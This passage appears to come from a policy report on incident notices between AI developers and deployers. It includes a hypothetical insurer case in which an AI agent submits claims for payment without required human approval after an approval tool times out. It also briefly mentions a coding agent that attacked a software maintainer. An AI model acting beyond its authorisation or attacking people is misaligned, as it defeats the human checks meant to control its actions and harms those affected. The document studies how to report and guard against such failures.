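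Some flaws are both. If attackers are already using one, silence protects nobody except perhaps the developer's reputation.

Taken together, these arguments favour wide duties to send short notices and narrow duties to send long ones. The table gives one possible version.

| Event | Deployer to developer | Developer to deployers |
|---|---|---|
| The model may have contributed to a death, serious injury or large loss | Within 24 hours | As soon as it suspects that other deployers are at risk |
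| An agent takes a significant action without authority | Within 24 hours | As soon as it suspects that other agents could do the same |
| Someone seems to be using the model to plan serious violence | Immediately, and to the police if there is a threat to life | Only to a deployer whose service the same person seems to be using |
| A new near miss or a repeatable dangerous answer | Within 10 working days | Within 10 working days of reproducing it |
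| A known, minor fault | In a quarterly count | When the total exceeds a published tolerance |

The two columns are deliberately unequal. A deployer should report even a single suspicious event because it cannot tell whether others have seen the same thing. A developer should normally verify an incident before warning deployers, because the warning may cause thousands of companies to change or suspend a product. If somebody could die in the meantime, however, the developer should not spend weeks checking.

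### Two notices about one failure

In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses an AI agent to submit claims for payment. An employee must approve any claim above $5,000 through a separate approval tool. On 2 March the tool times out repeatedly, and the agent submits 14 large claims without approval. Staff stop 12 of them, but the insurer pays the other two. The next morning, the insurer writes to the model's developer.

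| Field | The insurer's notice, 3 March | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agent submitted 14 claims without the required approval. Two payments went out, worth $19,400. Cause unknown. | A first notice can give only what the sender knows, as under the banking rule |
| Current state | Automatic submission is off. | Arnold and Llerena ask whether any harm is continuing |
| Model and settings | Dated model version, version of the insurer's agent software, temperature setting, route used to reach the model | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends these so that investigators can group similar incidents and re-run them |
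| Tools | Name and version of the approval tool, what it lets the agent do, and the time-out error it returned | The same paper lists tool versions, permitted actions and errors |
| Frequency | 14 failures in 31 time-outs; none in 2,579 other claims | The developer can compare the rate with other deployers' |
| Evidence | 14 request numbers, and logs without claimants' names | The paper advises removing sensitive details from logs in a first report |
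| Preservation | Insurer is keeping full logs for six months and asks the developer to do the same. | GovAI wants rules on which data developers must preserve |
| Contact and limits | Named engineer with a telephone number. Developer may describe the fault to others but not name the insurer. | The banking rule's chosen contact; confidentiality encourages candour |

The request numbers let the developer find the exchanges in its own logs without the insurer copying any customer's details. They are useless if the developer keeps no logs, or if the insurer uses a cloud host that withholds its logs. In that case, the developer may see only the insurer's redacted logs, and the insurer should also send the host a copy of the notice.

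*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* advises both companies to keep much more than they send. The full record would include every input and output, the agent's written reasoning, the results each tool returned, and the state of the tool before and after. It would also cover the scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools. In this case the scaffolding could have caused the incident by turning the time-out into a blank reply that the model took for consent. The paper suggests keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when something goes wrong. For agents that do risky work, such as spending money, the period would be longer from the start.

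The developer manages to reproduce the failure and writes to other customers six days later.

| Field | The developer's notice, 9 March | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Customers whose agents use this model version with an approval or payment tool | Banking regulators limit notice to affected customers |
| Fault | When an approval tool fails to answer, the agent may continue as though it had approval. This happened in 9 of 200 tests. | Deployers can judge how much the fault matters to them |
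| Versions | Present in the version released on 12 January. The previous version did not fail in 200 tests. | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends a change log for every version |
| Immediate action | Make the payment system reject any claim without an approval code. Do not rely on instructions to the model. | Bommasani and colleagues would give early notice to those who can reduce the risk |
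| Past outputs | Search logs since 12 January for time-outs followed by a submission. | Some customers may have made payments without noticing |
| Unknowns | Whether other tool errors have the same effect. Next update by 16 March. | A later update allows an early notice without guesswork |
| Details withheld | The inputs that cause the failure most reliably | A fraudster could use them |
| Replies | Address for customers who find similar cases | Further cases would show whether the fault is wider |

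The developer gives the number of tests and does not call the previous version safe, because a version that failed 1.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 200 tests (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). A deployer that switches back to it should therefore still add the check on approval codes.

The second notice does not mention the insurer and is sent before a new version of the model is released. A deployer could act on it the same day. It also reveals that time-outs are the weak point, which a fraudster might exploit, but a deployer could hardly protect itself without knowing that.

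### What the notices cannot do for open-weight models

If the insurer had downloaded the model, it could still send its notice, as long as the developer published an address for incident reports. The developer could run the same test on the original model, but a good result would not show that the insurer's copy was sound if the insurer had retrained it. In that case, the insurer would have to share its retrained model or investigate alone.

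Warning deployers would be even harder for the developer, because it has no customer list. It could invite deployers to register for private warnings, and cloud hosts could forward the warnings to their customers. Other deployers would have to rely on a public notice on the download page, which fraudsters could also read.

Sometimes nobody knows where to send a notice. In one of the two cases that Gomez and colleagues classed as an alert, the coding agent's attack on the software maintainer, neither the agent's operator nor its underlying model could be identified from the available accounts. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to those responsible for them. These may work for a model on a developer's own servers, but someone running a private copy could often remove them, as they could a watermark.
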